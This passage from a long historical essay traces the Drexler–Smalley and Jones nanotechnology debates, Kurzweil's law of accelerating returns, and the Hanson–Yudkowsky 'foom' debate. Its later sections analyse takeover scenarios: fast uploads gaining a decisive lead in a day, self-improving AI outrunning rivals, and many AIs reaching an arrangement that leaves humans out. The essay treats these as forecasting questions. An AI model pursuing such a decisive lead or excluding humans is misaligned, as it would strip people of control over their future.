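For recursive improvement, the length of that list matters most. As an invented example, suppose an assembler needs 20 kinds of reaction to build its successor, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all 20 work is only 12 percent. If chemists can find one equally good substitute for each reaction, the chance rises to 82 percent. Drexler's advice to try something else could therefore help considerably, provided that substitutes exist. Neither man could say how many do, because hardly anyone had done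 the experiments.

By the end, Smalley had shifted from arguing that too few fingers would fit to arguing that too few reactions would work. Drexler agreed that fingers for single atoms were impossible but denied ever having proposed them, and his advice to choose another target implies that some products would be out of reach. He also wrote that nanofactories would take a "multistage systems engineering effort", starting with machines that work in a liquid, as in *Nanosystems*. He did not say which reactions researchers would use to get from one stage to the next. Smalley took the lack of a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow. Some reactions can now be named, since chemists at CBN Nano Technologies placed carbon mechanically in 2026, an experiment that Future Timeline (2026) describes as a move from theory towards practical demonstration.

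In 2004, Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019 for the first assembler or nanofactory. They based this on the 45 years between the first hand-operated replicator made of blocks, in 1957, and the first fully automatic one, made of Lego, in 2002. Biologists had put together a living amoeba by hand from the parts of others in 1970, and again from more parts in 1974, and adding 45 years to those dates gave the forecast. No assembler or nanofactory was built in that period. A single interval between two toys was a weak basis for a forecast, and Freitas and Merkle themselves thought that money would matter more than technical difficulty.

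### Jones's case for soft machines

In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), the British physicist Richard Jones argued that Drexler's kind of machine would be working against the physics of its own scale, though he did not think that assemblers broke any law of nature. Water is as thick as molasses to an object that small. Molecules constantly bombard it, making its parts bend and shake (Brownian motion), and surfaces attract each other strongly enough to stick.

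Cells make use of all this. Their molecules drift and collide until matching surfaces meet and hold, which is how a virus or a ribosome assembles itself. Their proteins do mechanical work by changing shape as the bombardment jostles them. Drexler had argued that engineers with better materials than protein ought to outdo biology. Jones replied that billions of years of evolution had adapted life very closely to this environment, and that shrunken gears and bearings had no such advantage. He had a chance to say so to Drexler's supporters in 2005, when the organisers of a Foresight meeting in San Francisco invited him, as he recalls in Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*.

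Drexler's remedy for shaking is stiffness, and a standard formula shows how much it helps. In any one direction, the typical thermal displacement of an arm's tip is

√(thermal energy ÷ stiffness)

where the thermal energy at room temperature is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Stiffness is the force it takes to push the tip aside by a given distance, in newtons per metre. The table takes an error of 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a carbon bond, as the point where the tip might react with the wrong atom.

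| Stiffness of the arm | Typical displacement | Share of the time the tip is more than 0.1 nm off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.2 nm | 62 percent |
| 10 N/m | 0.02 nm | about one part in a million |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | about one part in 270 billion |

Only a stiff arm can do this work, and it does it very well. Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 reduces the errors by a factor of more than 200,000, so for a single arm, Brownian motion looks like a problem engineers can solve.

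Jones also worried about the rest of the machinery around the arm. Surfaces have to slide past each other without sticking or wasting energy through friction, parts have to fit closely while they shake, and stray molecules have to stay out of the gears. In a 2008 article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, he wrote that nobody knows whether complex, rigid machinery could survive at that scale. He added that its economic importance would be "virtually nil" if it worked only in a cold vacuum.

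That last step applies to medical robots in the bloodstream, which have to work in warm, salty water full of proteins, but not to a factory, which can keep its machinery in a sealed chamber and send the products out. Chip makers already do much of their work in vacuum, and they are hugely important to the economy.

The Foresight Institute replied mildly. It noted that Jones had never claimed tiny robots would violate the laws of physics, as the magazine's contents page suggested. It accepted that soft machines held great promise for the near term, and conceded that, seventeen years after Drexler's thesis, building with diamond was still "in the very early stages of computer simulation".

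### From soft machines to hard ones

Jones and Drexler disagreed mainly about what should follow the first generation of nanomachines. Drexler had always planned to begin with protein, a very soft material, and in 2003 he still recommended starting with self-assembly in a liquid. He expected the soft machines to build hard ones and then drop out of use. Jones thought engineers should go on making soft machines, first with parts taken from cells and later with synthetic materials that work on the same principles.

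Recursive improvement can continue with Jones's approach. Biologists use enzymes to cut and copy DNA, then use that DNA to make new enzymes, some of which are better tools. But people choose the targets, run the tests and pick the winners, so most of the improvement comes from outside the machines. The approach has also produced useful things, such as the particles that carry messenger RNA into cells in the Covid vaccines, which Jones counts as soft machines.

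The ceiling may be lower, however. Jones wrote that he would be "very surprised" if engineers could make a form of life better than the one evolution found. On the same S-shaped curve as before, capability after four generations reaches 14.9 if the ceiling is 100, with most of its growth still ahead, and 8.1 if the ceiling is 10, with its growth almost finished. After three generations the figures are 7.7 and 5.7, and someone who had watched only that far might not guess how differently the two cases end.

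How far machines can improve on biology depends on the task. Evolution may well have come close to the best possible machine for living in warm water. It has not produced the strongest material or the fastest computer, because no organism is made of diamond and nerves are much slower than wires. Jones's argument is therefore good evidence against artificial organisms that outcompete natural ones, but weaker evidence against a sealed factory that makes strong materials.

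### What the committees recommended and what Britain funded

Both Drexler and his critics could welcome parts of the official review, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). Its committee had to judge whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing materials and devices. Taken literally, self-assembly is how viruses form, and assemblers would make it unnecessary. The committee held a workshop in February 2005 and divided the question in two so that it could also consider Drexler's proposal, manufacturing by chemistry at chosen sites.

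The committee declined to vouch for Drexler's figures for speed and error rates, and said that nobody could yet predict which research would lead to systems much better than biology's. It favoured funding experiments to test the theoretical models. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls the recommendations favourable and says that they ran counter to federal science politics. They did favour research, but the committee treated the speed of the first machine as unknown, and every estimate of how fast later generations would follow depends on that speed.

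In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, an American research organisation that helps to run several national laboratories, published a roadmap for "productive nanosystems", their term for systems of nanomachines that make things. It recommended work on several routes to atomic precision at once, including scanning probes and self-assembling biological molecules. This approach was closer to Drexler's proposal of 1981 than to the free-floating assemblers of 1986. The roadmap did not come with the money to carry it out.

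Britain funded one of the few public programmes that shared the aim of Drexler's designs. In January 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, brought scientists together for a week to devise projects on the "software control of matter", meaning machines that would assemble molecules to a programmed design. Jones, the best-informed critic of Drexler's designs, directed the workshop. The council funded three projects, one of which aimed to build an artificial machine that would join molecular building blocks in a chosen order, much as a ribosome does.

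### Gray goo and an American taboo

The American debate was so bitter for reasons outside chemistry. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He had read *Engines of Creation*, and gray goo was among his fears. *Techno-pipe dreams* (Ball, 2026) quotes his call to give up some kinds of research altogether, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Two years later Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had swarms of tiny flying robots infecting people, and University of Toronto Magazine notes that by then many people associated nanotechnology with gray goo, fairly or not.

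This was awkward for scientists who wanted public money for better materials and electronics. The US government had started its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Smalley believed that frightening stories threatened support for it. Before visiting about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, he read 30 of their essays and found that nearly half assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible. Most of the writers were deeply worried. At the end of the debate, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

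Smalley had a reason to prefer the conclusion that assemblers were impossible, since nobody would then have to fear them, but that does not make the conclusion false. Drexler had a reason to prefer the opposite conclusion, because his reputation rested on it. He argued that false reassurance would eventually backfire, and that the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research first.

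Drexler also tried to dispel the idea of gray goo. In a comment on an article in the *Journal of Nanobiotechnology*, he called the scenarios popular fantasies that had grown out of a few statements in his first book, and said that *Nanosystems* had made even those statements obsolete. In a notice titled *Nanobots Not Needed*, other advocates blamed science fiction for the confusion and said that it might hold back useful research. Neither effort did much good, because a swarm of robots is easier for a journalist to describe, and much more exciting, than a tabletop factory supplied with purified chemicals.

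Drexler says that American science politics then put the subject off limits. When the debate appeared, KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described national policy as excluding molecular assembly. Drexler told Smalley that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had impeded American progress. The New Atlantis (2004) took his side, arguing that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him and that politicians who voted for nanotechnology believed they were paying for his version of it, rather than for consumer products such as stain-resistant trousers.

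About twenty years later, Jones accepts that the debates were bad-tempered but not that they stopped the science. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he points out that a young scientist can make a career by proving a Nobel laureate wrong, and that an American quarrel did not bind scientists elsewhere. He also asks why China has not developed the technology if it is easy. He sees little progress on the six practical obstacles he listed in 2005.

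This is a good reply to the claim that politics alone was to blame, but it is weaker evidence that the machines can't work, because few groups anywhere had the money to try. Poor funding and a very hard problem would each have produced the same lack of results. The two explanations call for different remedies, though, because money can help with a difficult obstacle but can't fix a design based on the wrong lesson from biology.

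### Inevitable progress as a way to build a field

The historian Cyrus Mody approached the dispute differently in *Small, but Determined* (2004), asking why people in nanotechnology so often talked as if its progress were inevitable. In his account, promoters of a new technology use such talk to attract researchers, investors and officials, who then make the technology more likely to arrive.

Mody's main example is *Engines of Creation*, in which Drexler wrote that "each step will bring the next in reach" and also bring immediate rewards, so competition would keep development going whether people wanted it or not. Drexler treated the ribosome, which had existed for three billion years, as proof that assemblers were possible. Mody noticed that Smalley's objections are aimed at this reasoning. Someone who does not accept that a ribosome is a primitive assembler has no reason to expect the later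 steps.

Drexler's critics also made such promises. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanning tunnelling microscope, drew a chart in which the sizes of electronic parts and chemists' molecules converge over the years as the parts shrink and the molecules grow. A witness told the US Senate in 2002 that a worldwide race was on and that America must stay in the lead. Researchers who wanted a respectable, well-funded discipline kept the idea that progress was inevitable but excluded Drexler, which Mody calls his "ritual expulsion". The historian Patrick McCray (2012) writes that promoters of space colonies and life extension also often saw technology as a deterministic force that would bring desirable change.

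Mody's analysis identifies an input that the four-step argument leaves out. Building the first generation of machines takes laboratories, salaries and people who believe the second generation is worth waiting for, and calling later generations inevitable is one way to get them. This worked in the United States, where most of the money went to chemistry and materials science. The analysis does not show that the argument is wrong, since people can have a motive for saying something true.

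### Two verdicts from 2026

Philip Ball, a British science writer, had doubts about small gears from the start. In 2002, in a passage that Mody quotes, he wrote that shrinking mechanical engineering overlooked "better, more inventive ways of engineering at this scale". In a harsher 2026 essay, he recalls that at the end of the twentieth century nanotechnology, not AI, was the expected source of both utopia and catastrophe, and he compares gray goo with present fears of superintelligent machines. The essay's subtitle is a warning not to be tricked again by Silicon Valley's "magical thinking".

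The record gives Ball good reason to distrust confident dates. The comparison with AI is limited, because nobody has ever had an assembler to test, whereas even Jones says no one can doubt AI's huge progress.

The American statistician Cosma Shalizi also stopped believing in Drexler's vision, but he judges Drexler more kindly. In *Nanotechnology*, Shalizi (2026) recalls that *Engines of Creation* "clicked" for him in about 1990. By March 2004, three months after the debate with Smalley appeared, he no longer thought that molecular machines would radically change the world. He wrote in July 2026 that molecular technology had kept improving since then, but in ways that were wetter, messier and more subject to chance than Drexler imagined, even when developed by people Drexler inspired. He does not attribute this to stupidity or closed minds. He expects powerful molecular technologies to come,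 and to look more like biology than clockwork. He also thinks that without the mechanical vision, existing nanotechnology would have arrived later or not at all.

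## 1999 to 2013: from nanomachines to forecasts of runaway progress

While chemists argued about the first assembler, other writers extended the argument to technology as a whole. They reasoned that if tools make better tools, technology should speed up its own progress, and nanotechnology would be one result among many, whether or not anyone followed Drexler's plan. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave this idea its best-known form in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he called it the law of accelerating returns.

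### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explained the law to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2003, eight months before the letters between Drexler and Smalley appeared. *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (Kurzweil, 2003) describes two feedback loops. In the first, people use the methods developed in one stage of progress to create the next stage, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. In the second, people put more money and effort into a technology as it becomes more effective, which speeds up its progress further.

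Kurzweil accepted that any single method follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. But as its progress slows, pressure builds for a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. He expected this chain of S-curves to add up to exponential growth that continues after each method levels off.

His best data came from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found exponential growth through five kinds of hardware, ending with the integrated circuit. It took 90 years to reach a million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2003 the speed available at that price was rising by that much every day. He also pointed to the human genome. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so many of them thought the goal of finishing in 15 years was absurd. The project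 finished slightly early.

Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. If it keeps doubling at that pace, the twenty-first century will contain about 14,800 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His own figure was 20,000 years, because he thought the doubling time was itself getting shorter. His forecast is mild compared with Hall's Zeno's Factory, in which an endless series of improvements fits into eight days, because a rate that doubles every decade becomes enormous but never infinite.

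Kurzweil's version also doesn't depend on any particular first machine. He told the committee that nanotechnology was advancing in small steps on hundreds of fronts, so one failed project would hardly matter. Much of what Smalley said about assemblers therefore doesn't apply to Kurzweil's forecast. But the forecast is also vaguer, since progress on hundreds of fronts need not include a machine that can build its successor.

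### Is it really a law?

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2011) disputes the mathematics behind the Singularity, a popular name for a burst of progress too fast for unaided people to follow, which Kurzweil expected around the middle of this century. Modis argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. He estimates that growth starts to look explosive by the time it reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling. At that point the S-curve is only 13 percent below a true exponential with the same start, so the two would be hard to tell apart in the data.

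Kurzweil had already granted that each method has a ceiling. The disagreement is over whether another method always takes over, and five successful replacements in computing can't settle that. Travel speeds rose as people moved from horses to trains, propeller planes and jets, but most passengers today fly no faster than passengers did in the 1960s.

Modis also says that the exponential pattern implies more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which can now be tested. That claim would be hard to defend, even allowing for the progress in AI. But this exponential is steeper than the one Kurzweil gave Congress, in which the rate of progress doubles every ten years. On Kurzweil's curve, 2025 would contain less than half as much progress as the twentieth century, and no single year would exceed that century's total until about 2040. The test therefore counts against the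 steeper curve but not against Kurzweil's.

Any such count depends on what qualifies as a milestone. The American computer scientist Jaron Lanier made this objection in Edge's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether the trends just connect dots that somebody has picked. He thought that science moves in bursts, with physics surging around 1900 and biology a century later. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a later chapter by Modis, criticizes missing definitions and unstated uncertainties. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking, though a reader fairly replied that the charge is much less useful without specific examples, of which airliners are one.

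Computing power per dollar is harder to dismiss, because people can measure it. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, humanity's computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. The doubling time therefore fell from about 16 months to 12, the kind of acceleration Kurzweil described. But the same article reports that, according to Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundred times less computing in 2023 than he had forecast. If computing power doubles every year, progress is between six and seven years behind his forecast, which is a respectable error for a prediction made two decades ahead but a large one for a supposed law.

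Even a perfect curve would not show what is driving it. The American economist Robin Hanson (1999) points out in *Dreams of Autarky* that smaller chips keep getting harder to design, but a richer world can afford to spend more on designing them. Some of the acceleration in computing therefore comes from money earned by farms, banks and car factories. Kurzweil's second loop allows for this outside money, but with it the curve for computing could rise steeply even if the feedback gain *k* of computers improving computers were well below 1.

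### What Kurzweil told Congress

In the testimony's most specific forecast, Kurzweil said that electronic and mechanical technologies were both shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s.

The figure of 5.6 closely matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If twice as many transistors fit in the same area every two years, the width of each must halve every four years, which means it shrinks by a factor of 5.7 over a decade. The figure was therefore reasonable for chips as of 2003, but Kurzweil extended it to machinery in general, which has no record of shrinking at that rate.

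His conclusion does not follow even if the number is right. From 2003 to 2029, things would shrink by a factor of about 88, so a part one centimetre long would become about a tenth of a millimetre long. Only parts that were already smaller than about 9 micrometres, roughly the size of a red blood cell, would shrink below 100 nanometres, the usual upper limit for calling something nanotechnology. Most technology in 2003 consisted of things like engines, pipes and furniture, which nobody wanted to make that small.

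Chips kept shrinking, but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Between 2003 and 2026, the closest spacing of wires on leading chips fell from roughly 350 nanometres to a little over 20, a factor of about 15. At Kurzweil's rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 53. Manufacturers' names for their processes went from "130 nanometres" to "2 nanometres", but this doesn't support his rate, because those names long ago stopped describing the size of anything on the chip.

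He also expected Moore's law to end before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing, probably with carbon nanotubes, to become the dominant hardware during the 2010s, but silicon still dominates. Glasses and contact lenses that write images directly onto the retina were supposed to make computers disappear as separate objects by 2010. He expected robots the size of blood cells by about 2033, so that forecast could still come true. But he also expected nanotechnology in the 2020s to make almost any product for pennies per pound, which no factory can do.

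The forecast seems to have failed mainly because "nanotechnology" had two meanings. The broad meaning covers anything with features under about 100 nanometres, and Kurzweil noted that electronics already qualified. The narrow meaning, which the cheap products and tiny robots belong to, requires machines that build things from molecules. Shrinking transistors is progress in the broad sense but does very little to produce such machines, since a transistor of any size cannot build anything.

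### Could one group run away with it?

The acceleration Kurzweil describes is spread across the whole world economy. In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating on their shared blog whether a small group could have such a loop of improvement to itself and pull ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

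Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew of was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson thought it failed because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

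Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have won, but gave a different reason. Word processing makes typing easier, but typing is a small part of the work of having ideas. An expected gain of 20 percent might be only 2 percent, and little of that would help anyone invent the next tool. Most of the progress Engelbart used also came from outside his laboratory. If a group produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work raises its overall speed by half a percent. Ten such improvements would make it about 5 percent faster. A group that produced all of its own progress would be 58 times as fast after the same ten improvements.

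### "Total Nano Domination"

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to nanomachines in "Total Nano Domination", a post of 27 November 2008. He wrote that computers help people make computers, since programmers use software to write software and engineers use it to design chips. Yet no person, group or country had turned a lead in computing into one that kept growing. He wondered whether nanotechnology would spread in the same gradual way.

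It might not, because a software company has to buy its chips from a supplier such as Intel and its power from an electric company. However much it improves its own software, it can't improve those products or make them cheaper. A group with mature nanotechnology would depend much less on suppliers. For a machine that builds with atoms, the environment holds "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts", and if the machine can make solar cells, it can supply its own power. The group could then make its own supplies, and each improvement would speed up the production of everything it used.

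The spare parts are attached to one another, and separating them would take a lot of energy, as in the Singapore scenario. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a larger share of the improvements happen inside the group, so that more of each gain feeds into the next, not that the group be completely independent.

He then spent much of the post on reasons this might never give anyone a decisive lead. Self-replication is a very advanced ability, and biology makes it look easier than it is because all living things evolved with it. Until it arrives, each laboratory contributes a small fraction of the world's progress and depends on others for equipment, electricity and most of its science. He wrote that nanotechnology was so far developing just as computing had.

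Self-replication would arrive gradually. A machine might make 25 percent of itself, then 50, 90 and 99, and still need one expensive chip from outside. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, others would have machines that could do so from purified supplies, and still others would be building some on assembly lines. The old nuclear arsenals would also still exist.

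Yudkowsky also took up the military version of the argument, which Drexler had made in 1986. Suppose that a hundred groups are trying to build replicators and one succeeds a week early. That lead might not be enough to take control, even though Freitas had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread across the Earth in two days. The group would also need weapons or means of surveillance, which somebody would have to design and debug. Yudkowsky thought that *Nanosystems* made properly cautious assumptions everywhere he could see except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails at once, visibly and without side effects. It still takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want, even though they have complete control over every bit.

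This is a strong point against a sudden leap, and it applies more strongly to Hall's 18 successive designs than to Phoenix's series of larger and larger copies. But if debugging were as fast as manufacturing, the week's lead might be enough.

### A lead of one day

The second half of the post supposes that the world has reached mature nanotechnology gradually and safely, with many countries sharing the work. Several teams are racing to build uploads, working copies of human brains that run on computers. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its uploads still have faults, but they are sane and clever enough to start fixing themselves, while the rivals' uploads suffer seizures and memory failures.

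Because nanotechnology has already provided extremely fast computers, the first uploads think 10,000 times as fast as a person. In an hour they do about a year's thinking and make themselves ten times faster. In the next hour they become ten times faster again. The table continues the scenario at that speed to the end of the day.

| Period | Speed compared with a person | Thinking done by each upload |
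|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10,000 times | about 1 year |
| Second hour | 100,000 times | about 11 years |
| Remaining 22 hours | 1,000,000 times | about 2,500 years |

Even if uploaded minds never ran faster than 10,000 times human speed, a day's lead would give them 27 years of thought. If someone made the first uploads before nanotechnology existed, on computers that ran them at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead would give them 14 minutes. Yudkowsky pointed out that the danger therefore depends on which technology arrives first.

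Hanson asked in the thread whether "full-scale nanotech" meant fully automated, on-site production with a doubling time much shorter than a day, so that the leading team could soon have more uploads than all the others combined. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of material was not the main issue. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough to run more uploads than there were human researchers to compete with.

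The megawatt is optimistic. If each mind used 20 watts, as a brain does, a megawatt could run 50,000 minds at human speed or five at 10,000 times that speed, but not even one at a million times. Physics would allow much more efficient computers, but the team would need to have them already or build them within the hour. The supply chain matters most here, because if every upgrade meant ordering chips from a factory and waiting six months, the rivals would catch up long before the first delivery.

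Yudkowsky said he did not believe the details of this scenario. He used it to show that races become less stable as competitors bring more of their supply chain, and then more of their research, in-house. Today, a laboratory battery that performs 50 percent better is only a news item, because someone still has to build a factory to make it. If nanofactories could rebuild everything at once, a defence ministry might have five minutes to respond to the same news. In a world of fast uploads, a 50 percent gain in thinking speed would also speed up the search for the next gain.

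### Why nanotechnology was the easier case

In the same thread, Yudkowsky told Hanson that nanotechnology was the "simpler and less worrisome case" and gave several reasons why AI would be worse.

An AI that improves its own thinking gets better at making further improvements, while a nanofactory still needs somebody to design its products. The world also already had a great deal of computing hardware that nobody knew how to use for thinking, so the right program might already have the hardware it needed. Insights would matter more in AI than in nanotechnology, which could leave larger gaps between projects. AI projects had so little in common that they would struggle to trade improvements, and human brains could hardly use those improvements.

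For the last reason, even a close race might not protect people. Many AIs that advanced together and traded with one another could still reach an arrangement that left humans out, whereas two countries with nanofactories would at least both have human populations.

Two days later Yudkowsky sorted technologies into three groups. In the first, nobody can take over even if everyone keeps their discoveries secret. In the second, the leader can pull away unless people share their discoveries. In the third, one more discovery could let somebody take over, however much they had shared before. He put nanotechnology "probably" in the second group and AI in the third. On this view, the outcome with nanomachines would depend largely on whether people chose to cooperate.

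### Hanson's case for interdependence

Hanson doubted that anyone would want to bring a whole supply chain in-house. He had argued in 1999 that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient systems, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. He accepted that self-sufficiency is physically possible. But the modern world grew rich by giving it up, and a small group that cut itself off would lose the benefit of everyone else's specialised work.

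Hanson estimated that manufacturing took about 15 percent of economic output, including about 5 percent for machinery and other capital. Precise control of atoms would directly make only the capital cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a nanofactory would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors without people, which he thought would need far better AI than existed. He put the world economy's doubling time at roughly 15 years, so making the capital free would be worth about one year of growth.

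Those percentages describe what people were already buying, so they leave out products that nobody could make before. We can also learn little from them about weapons, where being first may matter more than low cost. Still, they are a useful correction to the idea that cheap copying alone would transform an economy.

Yudkowsky answered that automating one job among many brings only a small gain, because the process still has to run at human speed, and that the large gain comes when the last person leaves the factory floor. He argued that a factory built from atoms upwards would be easier to run without people, since its parts would behave more regularly, and compared it to the inside of a computer chip, where nobody could supervise each transistor. But he also thought it "extremely plausible" that automation would increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing, so the two were close on timing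 at least.

Hanson replied that a fully automated factory need not make everything itself, since different groups could automate different stages and send one another the parts. Large plants also often cost less per unit of output. For plants that process bulk materials, output grows with volume while cost grows more like surface area, so a plant with 1,000 times the output costs about 100 times as much.

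Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does most of its own work instead of sending hard problems to distant specialised machines. Hanson noted a few days later that computing was becoming less local. Later developments support his point, since giant data centres now do much of the heaviest computing. This shows that a general-purpose machine on every desk can be temporary, but it doesn't prove that nanofactories would go the same way, because moving matter costs far more than moving information.

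Leaks were another reason to expect a close race. Hanson argued that the more competitors can learn about one another's work, the more they copy the best of it, which keeps the leader from getting far ahead. Farming and industry had spread this way, unlike the first form of life, which seems to have wiped out every alternative. Yudkowsky pointed out that a team might share most of its work and still hold back one trick. If a project can do decades of research in a day, a spy may also have too little time to be useful. Leaks are therefore poor protection against a runaway leader in the upload scenario, though they work well when progress takes months or years.

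Hanson also worried about the effect of such talk. If people believe that a technology will give everything to the winner, they have a reason to stop sharing, which can help make the belief true. Yudkowsky's second group has this property for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky denied that it applied to AI, where he thought the landscape was steep regardless of what people believed.

### A clear view of a distant place

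Hanson took the radical case more seriously than his essay on self-sufficiency might suggest. His *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* begins with factories that put some atoms where people want them, then adds general-purpose plants, local production, plants so cheap that they usually stand idle, and finally plants that can copy themselves in much less than a year. He thought the early scenarios were more likely, but wrote that the last could give the first country or company to achieve it an advantage large and sudden enough to be destabilising. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive production had been just before. Its suddenness would depend on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether designs were ready to use.

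Hanson's main complaint about Drexler concerned the pace before that point. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, he called Drexler one of his heroes and said that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. He thought Drexler had carefully shown what mature nanotechnology could do, but he found no argument that it would come suddenly, except that people who already have it could do many things quickly. He replied that jet planes can circle the world in a day, but this hardly meant that the first country with any industry could conquer the world.

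Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way since 1986, without noticeable acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, his percentages give 63 to 243 more years, a little sooner than he said. The percentages are the weak part of the estimate, since nobody has a way to measure progress from proteins to nanofactories.

Hanson's estimate also assumes a steady pace, which believers in acceleration dispute. At their 1985 speed, biochemists would have needed 10,000 years to transcribe the genome. Phoenix (2003) had made a related point in reply to Hanson in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, arguing that technologies improve at different speeds and that computers took off with the transistor as they could not have with vacuum tubes. One good invention could therefore end a century of slow progress. But the genome project had a known goal and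 a working method that kept getting faster, and the transistor existed before anyone forecast what it would do to computing. In 2013 nanomachines had no equivalent of either, so Hanson's estimate was a reasonable default as long as people were still doing the research. A reader of his post made the same exception, and thought acceleration would be perfectly reasonable to expect if machine intelligence did a large part of the work.

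### From better machines to better minds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the debate into a problem that economists could work on. He started from a 1965 argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This is the same loop as Drexler's, but without nanomachines. Yudkowsky asked how large *k* would be for an AI that reinvests its improvements in itself.

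He took the symbol from nuclear physics, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first man-made chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, so it would have grown about 16,000-fold by the time Fermi's team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without them, *k* was only 0.9946, so the pile could not grow faster than the late neutrons allowed. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per generation would have been the same, but growth would have been about 1,200 times as fast because the generations would have been much shorter.

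Yudkowsky set out three possibilities for AI:

| Return on reinvested intelligence | His name for it | What he imagined |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Fizzle | Each gain leads to a smaller one, and better AIs are not worth their cost |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Combustion | AIs gradually speed up the whole economy, and no single AI matters much |
| Prompt *k* far above 1 | Explosion | One AI improves itself quickly, without waiting for new chip factories |

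The case for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. The combustion scenario is roughly Hanson's position, as Yudkowsky understood it, and could still mean an economy that doubles in anywhere from a month to a year. Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion was human evolution, which produced much more capable minds without each step taking longer than the last. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to redesign their brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own.

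The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from evolution, not from an AI reinvesting its gains, and the paper's other examples conflict. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, and computing power grew even faster. The number of scientific papers also grew exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single growth law covers all these cases, and that researchers should look for the causes behind each curve.

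Yudkowsky had put this objection to Kurzweil in person in 2001. Kurzweil's chart showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain, and Yudkowsky asked why such computers would not speed it up. Kurzweil answered that their intelligence was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky replied in the paper that if chips double in speed every 18 months with human researchers, then with researchers running on those chips, the doublings should take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and the chips should reach infinite speed after 36 months. He did not believe that result literally, but he argued that a trend produced by human engineers is a poor guide to what much faster engineers would do. He acknowledged that fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments and factories, so the real speed-up could be far smaller.

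The paper also returns to Hanson's question about leaks. Knowledge crosses borders, which is how China could grow by about 8 percent a year while Australia, already rich, grew by 3. Early humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because the humans' improved genes did not spread to the chimpanzees. Yudkowsky expected AI to be more like the human case, mainly because he thought the returns would be very large, though he respected Hanson's argument that AI systems might become similar enough to share improvements.

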